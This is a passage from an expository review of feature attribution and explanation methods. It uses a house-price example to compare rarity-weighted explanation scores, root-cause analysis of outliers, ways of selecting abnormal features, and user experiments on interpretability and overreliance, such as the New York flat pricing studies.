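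Zhu and colleagues illustrate the idea with the glass sample but did not test whether refusals help users. Whether the software would refuse in the balcony case depends on how it measures epistemic uncertainty. One of their measures uses disagreement among the trees of a random forest, but the trees might all make the same prediction because none can separate three balconies from two. Another uses the distance to the nearest training cases. It is more likely to indicate high uncertainty, although one unusual feature may have little effect on the distance if the house is otherwise ordinary.

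If the website withheld the whole explanation, it would also hide the attributions for size, location and renovation, which many past sales may support. If the model adds up the effects of its features, the website could split the balcony attribution instead. For the linear model, it could report that two balconies added 26,000, in line with past sales, and that the model added another 20,000 for the third, although its training data included no such house. For the model with indicators, the second amount would be −40,000, which should prompt a developer to look for a mistake.

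## Scores that weight causes by how improbable they were

All the attributions so far divide up an amount of money. Engineers who trace faults in computer systems want to explain an unusual event instead. If a website that normally responds at once takes ten seconds for one customer, they want to know which of the services behind it caused the delay. Several researchers, many of them at Amazon, have argued that this kind of *root-cause analysis* should favour improbable causes. Their argument is the strongest technical case for giving rare features more weight.

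For the house, the question changes from "what moved the predicted price away from the average?" to "what made such an improbable price happen?"

### The explanation score

Oesterle, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM*, define an *explanation score* for a cause:

Score = 1 − log P(event, given that the cause is set) / log P(event)

P(event) is how often the event happens in general. The other probability is how often it would happen if somebody forced the cause to be present and let everything else vary as usual. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a probability, so the fraction is the share of the event's surprisal that remains once the cause is present, and the score is the share that the cause removes. The base of the logarithm cancels out.

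Suppose a model predicts a price above 2 million only for houses with both three balconies and a prime location. One house in 1,000 has three balconies, one in 10 has a prime location, and the two are independent. The model then predicts a price above 2 million for one house in 10,000.

| What is set | Probability of the price | Remaining surprisal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0001 | 13.3 bits | 0 |
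| Prime location | 0.001 | 10.0 bits | 0.25 |
| Three balconies | 0.1 | 3.3 bits | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 0 bits | 1 |

The house needs both features equally, but the balconies score three times as high because they were the less likely of the two.

A score can't exceed 1, but it can fall far below zero if the cause makes the event less likely. Oesterle and colleagues give the example of a computer system that fails only when two components are both faulty. The first is faulty 10% of the time and the second 80%. When only the first is faulty, the system works, and the fault scores −18.3 as an explanation of this because it cuts the probability of working from 0.92 to 0.2.

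A cause's rarity raises its score only if the event requires that cause. If three balconies alone or a prime location alone were enough for the price, both would score 1, however rare they were. People in Icard and colleagues' experiments favoured the common cause in such cases, a reversal that neither the explanation score nor the Shapley value reproduces.

### Setting a cause and observing it

Oesterle and colleagues want an effect to score zero as an explanation of its own cause. For example, a price above 2 million is good evidence that a house has three balconies, but raising the price doesn't add a balcony. Their formula therefore uses the probability after *setting* a variable, which changes only what lies downstream of it, rather than the probability after *observing* it.

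The two probabilities can also differ for a genuine cause. *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events* (Haghighat and Janzing, 2026) describes a rare event that needs two common conditions which hardly ever occur together. In a housing version, half of all houses are in the old town. Every house outside it has a garage, but only one in 1,000 inside it does. The model predicts a very high price only for old-town houses with a garage, which make up one in 2,000 of all houses.

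A house observed to have a garage is almost certainly outside the old town, so the probability of the high price is still only about 1 in 1,000. If a garage is instead added to a house chosen at random, the probability is 1 in 2. The garage scores 0.91 if it is set and would score only 0.09 if it were observed. About half of all houses have a garage, so a common feature value can get a high score. The combination of a garage and the old town is rare, and Haghighat and Janzing would include the old town in the explanation as context.

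Setting a feature is easy when the event to be explained is a model's prediction, because the software can fill in the other features as it does for marginal Shapley values. Oesterle and colleagues consider this legitimate because a model's inputs do not cause one another within the model. Explaining an actual sale price is harder because location may influence what people build there.

### The argument for logarithms

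Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, start from a basic fact about probability. Learning something that is true of one house in 10 can make any other event at most 10 times as probable. A prime location can therefore raise the probability of the price from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 at best. They conclude that "a rare event can only be explained by other rare events". For example, something that happens every week cannot explain a sharp, unexpected fall in the Dow Jones index. (The limit applies to observing, which is why setting a garage can exceed it.)

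Logarithms suit this argument because they turn multiplication into addition. The balconies make the price 1,000 times as probable and the location makes it 10 times as probable, in either order. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the balconies contribute 3 of the 4 steps and the location contributes 1. Budhathoki and colleagues show that when an event requires several independent conditions, each contributes its own surprisal. They use Shapley values to divide up the logarithm of the probability, and averaging over all the orders then changes nothing.

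Haghighat and Janzing compare the logarithmic scale with two alternatives. In their example, an event requires two independent conditions, with probabilities of one in a billion and one in ten. On the logarithmic scale, the rarer condition gets 90%. A mean-based measure, which calculates how far setting the condition moves the event's probability towards 1, gives it about 10%. Shapley values that divide up the probability itself give it about 55%.

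| Measure | One in a billion | One in ten | Three balconies | Prime location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Mean-based | 0.10 | 0.0000000009 | 0.10 | 0.0009 |
| Shapley values of the probability | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The Shapley values are almost the same whether the rare condition has a probability of one in 1,000 or one in a billion, because the extra credit they give for rarity has an upper limit. The logarithmic score keeps rising as the probability falls.

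The mean-based measure favours the rare condition over the common one by more than 100 million to one, although its figure of 10% can make it seem to undervalue the rare condition. The figures for both conditions are low because neither has much effect without the other. The comparison is therefore a better argument against Shapley values of the probability than against the mean-based measure.

The argument for the logarithm is also partly circular. Haghighat and Janzing prefer the logarithm because they agree with the earlier papers that a much rarer factor should get much more attention, and the example shows the logarithm gives it more. Someone who thinks two equally necessary conditions deserve equal credit would prefer the Shapley values.

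Oesterle and colleagues have another reason that does not depend on this preference. In slides on their paper, they require that a variable's score not depend on how the other variables are grouped. Suppose the database replaces "prime location" with two independent features, a good neighbourhood and a nearby station, which occur together in one house in 10. The balconies' Shapley value falls from 0.55 to about 0.47, although nothing about the balconies has changed. Their explanation score stays at 0.75.

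The scores also reflect how often each feature would push other houses above 2 million. Adding three balconies to a random house would lead the model to price it above 2 million one time in 10, while moving a random house to a prime location would do so one time in 1,000. Haghighat and Janzing accept that what would have prevented a single event can matter, but they prefer explanations that apply to many cases. The difference between 0.75 and 0.25 doesn't help an owner who wants to know what would have kept her own house below 2 million, because removing either feature would have done so.

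A rare price can also occur without any single rare cause. Suppose the price depends on the sum of four independent features with bell-shaped distributions and equal spreads. About one house in 740 has a total at least three standard deviations above the average. In a house exactly at that threshold, each feature is typically only 1.5 standard deviations above its own average, a level that one house in 15 reaches. Haghighat and Janzing explain that extreme totals usually arise this way when the distributions are bell-shaped. A single extreme cause is more likely when the features have heavy tails, meaning that very large values are more common than a bell curve implies.

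### Tracing an outlier to its source

When variables influence one another, the most unusual value is not always the cause of the anomaly. Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019), in an earlier paper also called *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, give an example with two variables. The first is 2 standard deviations above its average. The second equals the first plus an independent disturbance that is 1 standard deviation above its own average. The second variable is therefore about 2.1 standard deviations above average, slightly more unusual than the first, even though most of its excess came from the first.

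They solve this by measuring how improbable each value is given its direct causes. Three balconies may be very rare among all houses but normal for a type of building designed with them. In that case, the unusual thing about the house is its building type.

Budhathoki and colleagues developed this into a full method. For each variable, the method replaces the disturbance that occurred with ordinary random ones and calculates how probable an outcome at least as extreme as the observed one would then be. In a made-up online shop, one customer's request is extremely slow at the web service, and other services are slow too. The method attributes 58% of the outlier to the web service, 40% to the database, and 1% each to the shipping and buying services, which were mostly passing on delays from elsewhere.

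*Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) presents SIREN, a newer method designed to avoid the calculations over many combinations of variables that Shapley values require. SIREN trains neural networks to estimate how steeply the logarithm of the probability changes as each disturbance changes. (Statisticians call this slope a "score", but it is unrelated to the explanation score.) It then simulates paths from the outlier back to normal data and adds up each variable's contribution along the way. The method keeps the efficiency property of Shapley values but not their symmetry, because variables have different positions in the causal graph.

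Nguyen and colleagues tested how well several methods ranked the true root causes, where 100 is a perfect ranking.

| Test | SIREN | Best other method | Ranking by unusualness alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random causal graphs | 85.0 | 75.7 | 41.6 |
| Delays in a cloud service | 92.1 | 92.2 | 43.8 |
| Delays in a supply chain, top-ranked cause only | 92.7 | 77.0 | 53.5 |

In the cloud test, the best other method was the one by Budhathoki and colleagues. The method in the last column, which matters most for the balcony claim, ranks variables by how many standard deviations they are from their averages and ignores how they affect the outcome. It came last in all three tests, so unusualness alone is a poor guide even when searching for faults.

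These tests cannot show whether a rare cause deserves more credit than a common one with the same effect. All three used simulated data, and Nguyen and colleagues created the root causes by making some disturbances abnormally large, so the right answer was always something abnormal.

Oesterle and colleagues ran a test closer to the house example, because it explained a model's predictions. They trained a model on 1,000 German loan applications and searched for the smallest set of features with an explanation score of almost 1. For one applicant whom the model rated high-risk, the set was age group, housing and job status. The prediction stayed the same when they replaced the other 18 features with random values. When they kept SHAP's top features instead, the prediction stayed the same only until they had replaced 16. Across many applicants, the two methods did about equally well on average.

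But this test made almost no use of the preference for rare causes. A set that scores nearly 1 almost guarantees the outcome, whether its values are rare or common. The advantage over SHAP was that the search also showed how many features were enough.

### How a normal value can get the blame

Surprisal can point to the wrong feature when features are correlated. Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, studied how to identify which sensor an attacker has tampered with. They measured the surprisal of every group of sensor readings and used Shapley values to divide it among the sensors. They proved that if the sensors are independent, this test is equivalent to checking each sensor's own surprisal, which is much simpler to calculate.

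They then simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and tampered only with the second. As the tampering grew, the probability that the Shapley test also flagged the first sensor approached 1. A test based on each sensor's own surprisal did not have this problem.

For example, suppose the first reading is average and the second is 6 standard deviations too high. The first reading is unremarkable on its own, but given the second, it should have been about 4.8 standard deviations above average, so an average reading looks extremely improbable. With natural logarithms, and leaving out constants, the first sensor's contribution is 0 if its reading is considered first and 32 if it is considered second, so its Shapley value is 16. The second sensor's Shapley value is 34. The tampered sensor still ranks higher, but both values may be above the threshold for raising an alarm.

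The same could happen with houses. If a typing error gives an ordinary house 33 bedrooms, its ordinary floor area also becomes improbable. Methods that use a causal graph reduce this risk by judging each value only against its causes, but they depend on having the right graph. When Budhathoki and colleagues deleted up to 40% of the links from their graph, the rankings got worse, although not worse than rankings by unusualness alone. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2026) presents a method that can shortlist root causes without a known graph, but only for linear systems and strong disturbances.

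### Rare according to which description?

Rarity alone does not raise the explanation score. Suppose one house in 100,000 has a purple front door, and the model ignores the colour of doors. Setting the door to purple leaves the probability of the price unchanged, so the door scores zero. Similarly, "three balconies with iron railings" is rarer than "three balconies", but it still scores 0.75 if the railings have no effect on the price. If ordinary attributions were reweighted by surprisal instead, each added detail would increase the balconies' score.

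Leaving out relevant details changes the score. Suppose an explanation groups balcony counts into ranges, and one house in 5 has "more than one balcony". To set a feature to a broad description like this, Haghighat and Janzing draw an actual value at random from the cases that fit it. Only one in 200 of the houses with more than one balcony has three, so setting "more than one balcony" raises the probability of the price only to 1 in 2,000. The score falls from 0.75 to 0.17, and the prime location, at 0.25, becomes the better explanation, even though the house and the model are the same.

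The scores also depend on how the event is described. Oesterle and colleagues' score does not work for continuous outcomes, so someone has to turn a price into an event, for example by choosing a threshold. In the earlier example of a house with four advantages that each add 100,000, the balconies score 0.56 and the other three score 0.15 each as explanations of a price of at least 900,000. If the threshold is 600,000 instead, all four score 1.

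A very precise event makes almost any detail important. Suppose the owner asks why the model's price is exactly 2,143,000, and the model gives this price only to houses that also have a floor area of exactly 287 square metres, as one house in 1,000 does. The floor area now scores 0.43, the same as the balconies, and the location scores 0.14. Yet people don't name an arbitrary value like 287 square metres as a reason.

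Every house is unique if it is described in enough detail. Suppose a house has 20 independent features, and for each one, about 37% of houses have a value at least as extreme. None of the values is unusual, but multiplying the 20 probabilities gives about 1 in 485 million. Without a correction, any system with many parts would look like an outlier, so Janzing and colleagues calculate how often the total surprisal would be at least this high. For this house, that is 47% of the time, which makes it ordinary.

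Users of Budhathoki and colleagues' method also have to decide what counts as extreme. In the market of studios and villas, the mid-sized house is the least extreme by distance from the average size, but the most extreme by how few houses share its size. The method accepts either measure.

Changing the reference population can also reverse the ranking. In a seaside resort where half of all houses have three balconies and one in 10 has a prime location, the balconies' score falls from 0.75 to 0.23 and the location's rises to 0.77. Both sets of scores are correct, so a website would have to show the owner which houses it is comparing hers with.

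The formula has no frequency to use for Honegger's house, because three balconies is an unseen value. Oesterle and colleagues assume that any cause they set has a probability above zero. If none of 21,000 past sales had three balconies, the true share could plausibly be anything up to about 1 in 7,000. With a prime location still at 1 in 10, the balconies' score could then be anywhere from 0.79 to almost 1. The balconies would score higher than the location throughout that range, but only if the model is right that they are needed for the price. Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge*, identify the same weakness in earlier root-cause methods, which rely on fitted models in regions with little data.

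## Pointing out unusual features to users

A website can draw the owner's attention to her balconies without altering any attribution. It first computes faithful attributions, drops the negligible ones, and then uses abnormality to decide which of the rest to show first. This is close to Molnar's request, since he asked for abnormal features to be included but not for their attributions to be enlarged.

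Suppose the reference is a plain house that the model prices at 500,000. The owner's house has the four familiar advantages, which add 100,000 each, and a sundial in the garden, which adds 500.

| Feature | Attribution | Houses that have it | What the website does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three balconies | 100,000 | 1 in 100 | Shows it first |
| Large size | 100,000 | 30 in 100 | Keeps it |
| Excellent location | 100,000 | 30 in 100 | Keeps it |
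| Recent renovation | 100,000 | 30 in 100 | Keeps it |
| Sundial | 500 | 1 in 1,000 | Drops it as negligible |

If the website has room for two reasons, it could write: "Three balconies, which 1 house in 100 has, added 100,000. Large size added another 100,000, and everything else added 200,500." These amounts sum to 400,500, the full gap between this house and the plain one. If the website left out the final clause, the other numbers would still be correct, but the owner might think that two features explained the whole price.

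The filter has to come before the sorting because the sundial is the rarest feature of the house and would otherwise be listed first. The cutoff is a matter of judgement. Here, a cutoff at 5% of the largest attribution would remove any feature with an attribution below 5,000. The cutoff should apply to the size of the attribution regardless of its sign, so that a rare defect that lowers the price by 100,000 stays on the list.

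Exact ties are unlikely in practice, so the website needs a rule for features that add different amounts. Suppose the balconies add 25,000 and size adds 300,000. If the website ranks every feature above the cutoff by rarity, the balconies come first, although size added twelve times as much. If it uses rarity only to break near-ties, size comes first and the balconies may not appear at all. As a compromise, the website could reserve one of three places for the rarest remaining feature and list the three by amount. This follows Molnar's advice and keeps the largest reason at the top.

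### Unusual for whom?

The table measures abnormality by counting houses, whereas *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines it by the judgment of the person who receives the explanation. The paper's framework adds a selection step to any method that produces attributions. People give their views on a small sample of cases, and a second model then predicts which features of a new case fit those views. The framework can select features for *relevance* (what the recipient would consider important to the task), *abnormality* (what they would find abnormal or surprising), or *changeability* (what they could alter).

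To identify abnormal features, Lai and colleagues suggest asking an engineer who is debugging a model which features it should not use. This catches cases that counting misses, such as Molnar's model that recognised wolves by the snow. An engineer would say beforehand that snow should not matter, and the software would then highlight the snow.

The two definitions can also disagree about the balconies, which are rare but would not surprise an estate agent who specialises in such houses.

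Lai and colleagues ran two experiments, with 118 and 161 people, and both selected words by relevance only. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from a model that was right about 85% of the time. LIME highlighted the ten words that most influenced each prediction, and the selection step greyed out the ones people were predicted to find irrelevant. In the first experiment, participants gave their own views on ten reviews beforehand, and in the second, the views came from a panel of similar people.

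The selected explanations improved participants' decisions and made them less likely to follow the model when it was wrong. Participants also felt they understood the model better. Some of the benefits came from letting participants give input, which increased their workload.

These results do not apply to abnormality, which Lai and colleagues describe as the opposite of relevance in some uses. Suppose an owner had said beforehand that size, location and renovation determine prices. A relevance filter would grey out the balconies, while an abnormality filter would highlight them and play down the three features the owner named.

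Whatever the software's goal, greying out features has the advantage that users can still check them. Lai and colleagues point out that hiding features loses information about how the model works. For debugging, they suggest leaving the original explanation intact and adding highlights.

### Asking a language model to pick the abnormal cause

*iLLuMinaTE* (Swamy, Romano and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to help explain predictions of whether a student will pass an online course. A standard method such as LIME first finds the influential features, for example the number of study sessions in week 5. The language model then selects some of these features according to a theory of explanation from the social sciences and writes a report, which a further prompt turns into short feedback.

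One of the eight sets of instructions is based on Hilton and Slugoski's abnormal conditions model. Its criteria are that causes be abnormal, recent and within the student's control, so any success could not be attributed to abnormality alone. Having three balconies would not fit the last criterion well, since an owner cannot easily add or remove one.

Swamy and colleagues showed 114 students sets of four explanations, three from their system and one from a standard method. The students preferred one of the system's explanations 89.52% of the time, compared with the 75% expected if they had chosen at random. If those preferences were split equally among the system's three explanations, each would have been chosen about 30% of the time, compared with about 10% for the standard explanation.

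Participants preferred the system's explanations to the standard ones, but this may have little to do with how the system selected causes. The standard explanations listed features under names such as "StdTimeBetweenSessions", while the system's explanations read like a note from a friendly professor, with advice for the coming weeks. Ratings of usefulness, trustworthiness and similar qualities did not differ significantly between prompts based on different theories. The study therefore gives no good reason to prefer the abnormal-conditions prompt to the others.

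The students were also imagining themselves in these courses, and Swamy and colleagues only simulated how the students' chosen actions would affect their results. The largest simulated gains followed explanations based on contrasts (28.2%) and on necessary and robust causes (24.9%).

An example in the paper's appendix shows a more basic difficulty. The prediction model predicted with 99.74% confidence that a student would pass. Three language models received the same data about the student and had to find the abnormal cause.

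- Gemma 2 9B chose the low number of sessions in week 5, at 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- GPT-4o chose the same low number of sessions, together with few clicks on videos.
- Llama 3 70B chose *high* engagement in week 5, including a high number of sessions.

The prompt contained the student's own values and the importance of each feature, but nothing about what other students did. Gemma still described the sessions as far below average. The scale runs from the least active student to the most active, so 0.09 could be ordinary if a few students studied far more than the rest. Low engagement is also an odd reason to expect a student to pass.

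All three models are old, and newer ones would probably not mistake a low number for a high one, as Llama did. But no language model can work out how rare a value is among these students if the prompt leaves out the frequencies. The quality checks could miss such errors. They tested whether a text selected causes "based on the abnormality of the causes", and a text can do that while being wrong about what is abnormal. Reports written with the abnormal-conditions prompt passed more than 95% of the checks.

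A house-price website could avoid this by counting the houses itself and giving the language model a finished sentence to include, such as "1 house in 100 has three balconies".

### Confusing an unusual value with a large attribution

In *From Feature Importance to Natural Language Explanations Using LLMs with RAG*, Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2024) built a system that answers a passenger's questions about what a self-driving car has recognised. They also want explanations to cite abnormal causes, but they take abnormality to mean "deviant or higher feature importance values".

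In the main example, the model classifies a street scene as a parking lot with 52% probability. Without the cars, the probability falls to 17%, so the cars get the highest importance score, 10 out of 10, and the system mentions them first. Cars are a good reason to classify a scene as a parking lot, but they are not unusual in one.

The villas and the purple door showed that a feature's value can be common and have a large attribution, or rare and have none. Molnar's advice concerns features that are both abnormal and influential, so following it requires measuring rarity and attribution separately. If abnormality just means a high attribution, it cannot break the tie between the balcony house's four advantages, which is its only purpose in the example.

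The same scene shows why the filter for negligible features should ignore the sign of a feature's effect. Removing the driveways raises the probability of a parking lot from 52% to 76%, the second-largest change of any feature. But the driveways get a score of zero, because the scale runs from the strongest evidence against the prediction to the strongest evidence for it. A filter that used these scores would therefore drop the driveways.

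Tekkesinoglu and Kunze tested the system on 42 scenarios without human participants. They checked whether the language model cited every feature with a score above 5. GPT-4 did so in 76% of scenarios and GPT-3.5 in 24%. Because this only requires finding the largest numbers in a table, the test doesn't measure whether a language model can recognise anything unusual.

| Way of selecting | What counts as abnormal | Are the balconies first? | Test with people |
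|---|---|---|---|
| Counting houses | A value that few houses share | Yes | None |
| Lai and colleagues | What the recipient would find surprising | Only if she did not expect them to matter | Tested relevance instead |
| Swamy and colleagues | Whatever a language model judges to be abnormal | Depends on the language model | No clear advantage over other prompts |
| Tekkesinoglu and Kunze | A high attribution | Tied with the other three | None |

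Newer studies examine related questions but don't answer this one. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants recorded their own choice before they saw an AI's suggestion, and in an exploratory analysis, their attention to the explanation depended on how surprising it was. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) had people evaluate explanations built from features chosen partly for how easy they were to understand, which is a different criterion from how unusual they are.

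In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing explanations selected by what a person expects. They predicted which choice a person was likely to make and explained how the AI's choice differed from it. In a study of 628 people, these contrastive explanations improved participants' ability to decide on their own more than explanations that only justified the AI's choice. The contrastive explanations covered whatever distinguished the two choices, whether it was rare or common. None of these studies compared showing a rare feature first with showing a common one first when the two had equal attributions.

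### Overpriced flats in New York

The best evidence on unusual homes comes from experiments in which people had to notice an oddity that the model did not account for. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; conference version 2021) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. All of them saw eight facts about each flat, such as its number of bedrooms and bathrooms, its floor area and its distance from the subway.

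The researchers varied only how they presented the model. Some participants saw a model that used two features, and others one that used all eight. Some saw the coefficients and how they produced the price, while others saw only the model's prediction. The predictions were rounded to the nearest 100,000 dollars and were the same for everyone on nearly every flat.

The two-feature model computes

price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

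This works reasonably well for ordinary flats, and the models explained 82% of the variance in prices. But it values a third bathroom as highly as the first, even if only one person sleeps there. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues took advantage of this by inventing a flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet (about 67 square metres). The model prices it at

350,000 × 3 + 1,000 × 726 − 260,000 = 1,516,000

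With one bathroom, the same flat would cost 816,000. The eight-feature model comes to 1,475,960, so everyone saw a prediction of 1.5 million.

The researchers also used a real flat with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It sold for 649,000, but the two-feature model predicted 1,190,000.

### Did seeing the coefficients help?

In Experiment 1, participants practised on ten flats and learned what each had sold for. They then saw twelve new ones, ending with the two unusual flats. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

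People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions. On ordinary flats, however, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box. Following it would have helped, because participants who adjusted its predictions did worse on average than the model alone, though better than a group that had no model.

Seeing the coefficients made people worse at correcting the model on the unusual flats. For the flat with three bathrooms, they stayed closer to the model's excessive prediction of 1.5 million than the black-box groups did. For the real flat with two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the prediction, but those who saw the coefficients made larger errors. The group without a model made the best estimates for this flat.

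Experiment 2 divided the prices by ten, in case participants found New York prices too strange to judge, and the results were similar. In Experiment 3, participants instead estimated all twelve prices before they were told about a model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. This time, seeing the coefficients made no significant difference to how well they corrected the model on either unusual flat.

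Experiment 3 also measured how much weight people gave to the model's prediction. Someone who first guesses 800,000, sees a prediction of 1.5 million and settles on 1,150,000 has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. This weight did not differ significantly between the two-feature model with visible coefficients and the eight-feature black box. Labelling the black box a "human expert" made no significant difference either.

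Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations for the change. One is that the coefficients give people so many numbers that they overlook the strange combination of rooms. Estimating the price themselves first would make them look at the flat. The other is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final estimate while looking at their own guess of the model's prediction. People who knew the coefficients guessed high, because they could calculate what the model would do. People with the black box guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would take the odd layout into account. In Experiment 3, everyone looked at their own first estimate of the price instead.

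### Adding a warning

Experiment 4 removed the guessing step and tested a warning. It had 800 participants and used only the two-feature model, with or without visible coefficients. The experiment reused the invented flat and added a stranger one, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the model priced at 1,140,000. Above each of these flats, half of the participants saw a message in red: "This apartment has an unusual combination of # Bedrooms and # Bathrooms." Another line asked them to take this into account.

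The table gives the results for the flat of 726 square feet. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if seeing the coefficients had no effect.

| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Effect of seeing the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Less correction (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Less correction (p < 0.001) |
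| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimates first | No significant difference (p = 0.85) |
| 4, without warning | 397 | No guess of the model's prediction | Less correction (p < 0.001) |
| 4, with warning | 403 | Message about the combination | No significant difference (p = 0.996) |

The warning moved people's estimates further from the model's excessive predictions for both flats. Without it, people who saw the coefficients corrected the model less than those who didn't, as before. They no longer had a guess of the prediction to anchor on, so anchoring cannot fully explain this difference. With the warning, the two groups' average estimates for the larger flat differed from the prediction by almost exactly the same amount.

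For the 350-square-foot flat, the evidence that the warning removed the difference is weaker (p = 0.10). The researchers also did not preregister a direct test of whether the warning shrank the gap. Both flats were invented and have no sale price, so the claim that estimates improved assumes that estimates further below the model's prediction are better. This is very plausible, because the prediction is almost certainly too high.

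### Why the attributions could not reveal the problem

The flat's combination of rooms is the problem, and neither model has a term for combinations. The two-feature model leaves out bedrooms. The eight-feature model includes them, but it adds separate amounts for bedrooms and bathrooms, regardless of how the two numbers compare.

The ten practice flats in Experiment 1 averaged 1.2 bathrooms and 902 square feet, and the two-feature model priced them at 1,062,000 on average. With these flats as background data, the invented flat gets the following Shapley values.

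- Bathrooms: 350,000 × (3 − 1.2) = +630,000
- Floor area: 1,000 × (726 − 902) = −176,000
- Bedrooms: 0

The attributed amounts add up to 454,000, which is exactly the difference between 1,516,000 and the average prediction. The explanation is perfectly faithful, but a family home with three bedrooms and three bathrooms would also get 630,000 for its bathrooms, so that number doesn't show whether a layout is sensible or absurd. Methods that attribute amounts to pairs of features would not help, because every such amount is zero in a model that only adds up separate effects.

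Putting the rarest feature first could even make matters worse. Three bathrooms are rarer than one bedroom, so the website would give the three bathrooms as the reason the owner's flat is expensive. This explanation is accurate, but it also sounds like a good reason to believe the prediction, whereas the warning in Experiment 4 presented the same bathrooms as a reason to doubt it.

Checking each feature separately can also miss an unusual combination. Of the 20 ordinary flats that participants saw in Experiment 1, six had one bedroom and five had two bathrooms, but none had both. The real flat that sold for 649,000 had one bedroom and two bathrooms, so only the combination was unusual.

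A website that points out unusual features needs two separate messages. One explains the prediction, using attributions from the model. The other compares the home with past sales, including combinations of features that the model does not use. For the three-balcony house, the second message might be that such houses are rare. For the New York flat, it would have to mention bedrooms, which any filter for negligible attributions would remove because their attribution in the two-feature model is zero.

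### From hand-written warnings to automatic ones

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues wrote their warning by hand, for flats they had designed to fool the model. They suggest training a second model to detect outliers but did not test one. Their participants never saw a warning about an unusual flat that the model had priced correctly, so the experiment cannot show whether people would then "correct" a good prediction. The participants were also lay people recruited online in the United States, and an estate agent might have noticed the third bathroom without help. The experiment used one linear model and flats from one neighbourhood.

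An automatic detector would have to avoid too many false alarms. Eight features form 28 pairs. If the software warned about the rarest 5% of combinations in each pair, and the pairs were independent, 76% of flats would trigger at least one warning. With a threshold of 0.1%, about 3% would. Even then, many warnings would concern combinations that have nothing to do with price, such as a distance from a school that is unusual for the number of days the flat has been on the market.

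Professionals may also disagree about whether they want such warnings. Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, showed four radiologists and four other physicians 26 chest X-rays with an AI's prediction of whether the patient had pneumonia. Some alerts said that an image differed from the training data, for example because it appeared to show a child. All four non-radiologists wanted these alerts in future, but only one radiologist did. One participant called an AI that made excuses for itself "more of a nuisance than anything".

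Four of the eight physicians said that the alert led them to disregard the AI. Disregarding it is sensible if the whole prediction is unreliable. But for a flat with too many bathrooms, the model's valuation of the floor area may still be useful, so a warning should name the suspicious combination of features. Radensky and colleagues then tested alerts about unusually high or low confidence with 33 radiologists. These alerts did not improve accuracy, and the study did not test alerts about unusual images.

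Pointing to the exact place where an AI goes wrong seems to help. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) compared an explanation that stopped after the AI's route had crossed a wall with one that highlighted the crossing in blue. People followed the mistaken AI less often when the explanation made the error easier to see. This part of the study had only 31 new participants. The researchers also knew where the mistake was, whereas a house-price website can detect only that a combination of features is rare.

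Relying on a well-written explanation instead of the warning could be risky. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, judged whether predictions were reliable. On cases unlike the training data, they were right 30% of the time without a written explanation and only 15% of the time with one. On familiar cases, they were right at least 95% of the time either way. The judges were language models rather than people, and GPT-4o hardly ever recognised an unreliable prediction, with or without an explanation. Still, the result fits the New York experiments, in which more information about how the model worked made its mistakes harder to notice.

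## How explanations change what users believe

A prediction may change what a homeowner believes about house prices, whether or not she trusts it. But she learns little from an unexpected price alone, because it doesn't show which of her beliefs was wrong.

Suppose an owner expects the model to price her house at 875,000, and it predicts 900,000. She is sure about everything except how much the model adds for her location and her balconies. Her uncertainty has a standard deviation of 15,000 for the location and 5,000 for the balconies. If these two beliefs are independent and normally distributed, she should divide the extra 25,000 in proportion to the squares of the standard deviations (225 million and 25 million), so nine-tenths goes to the location.

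| | Location | Balconies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation before seeing the price | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| Update from the price alone | +22,500 | +2,500 |
| Standard deviation after seeing the price | 4,743 | 4,743 |
| Total update if an explanation credits the balconies | 0 | +25,000 |

She now knows the exact sum of the two effects, but she is almost as unsure about the effect of the balconies as before. Seeing only the price, she mostly changed her belief about the location. If an explanation then shows that the location's effect is what she originally expected and the balconies' effect is 25,000 higher, she reverses that change and attributes the whole difference to the balconies.

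She may find that explanation hard to accept, since it implies that her estimate for the balconies was off by five standard deviations. If she thinks the explanation's balcony figure could also be wrong, with a standard deviation of 5,000, she should raise her estimate for the balconies by only about 13,200 and attribute the other 11,800 to the location.

The split depends on how unsure she is about each feature, not on how rare the feature is. A rare feature can also be one she is unsure about, because few people have seen how three balconies affect a price. If the standard deviations were swapped, she would attribute 22,500 to the balconies from the price alone, and the explanation would add little.

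### Learning about the model and about the market

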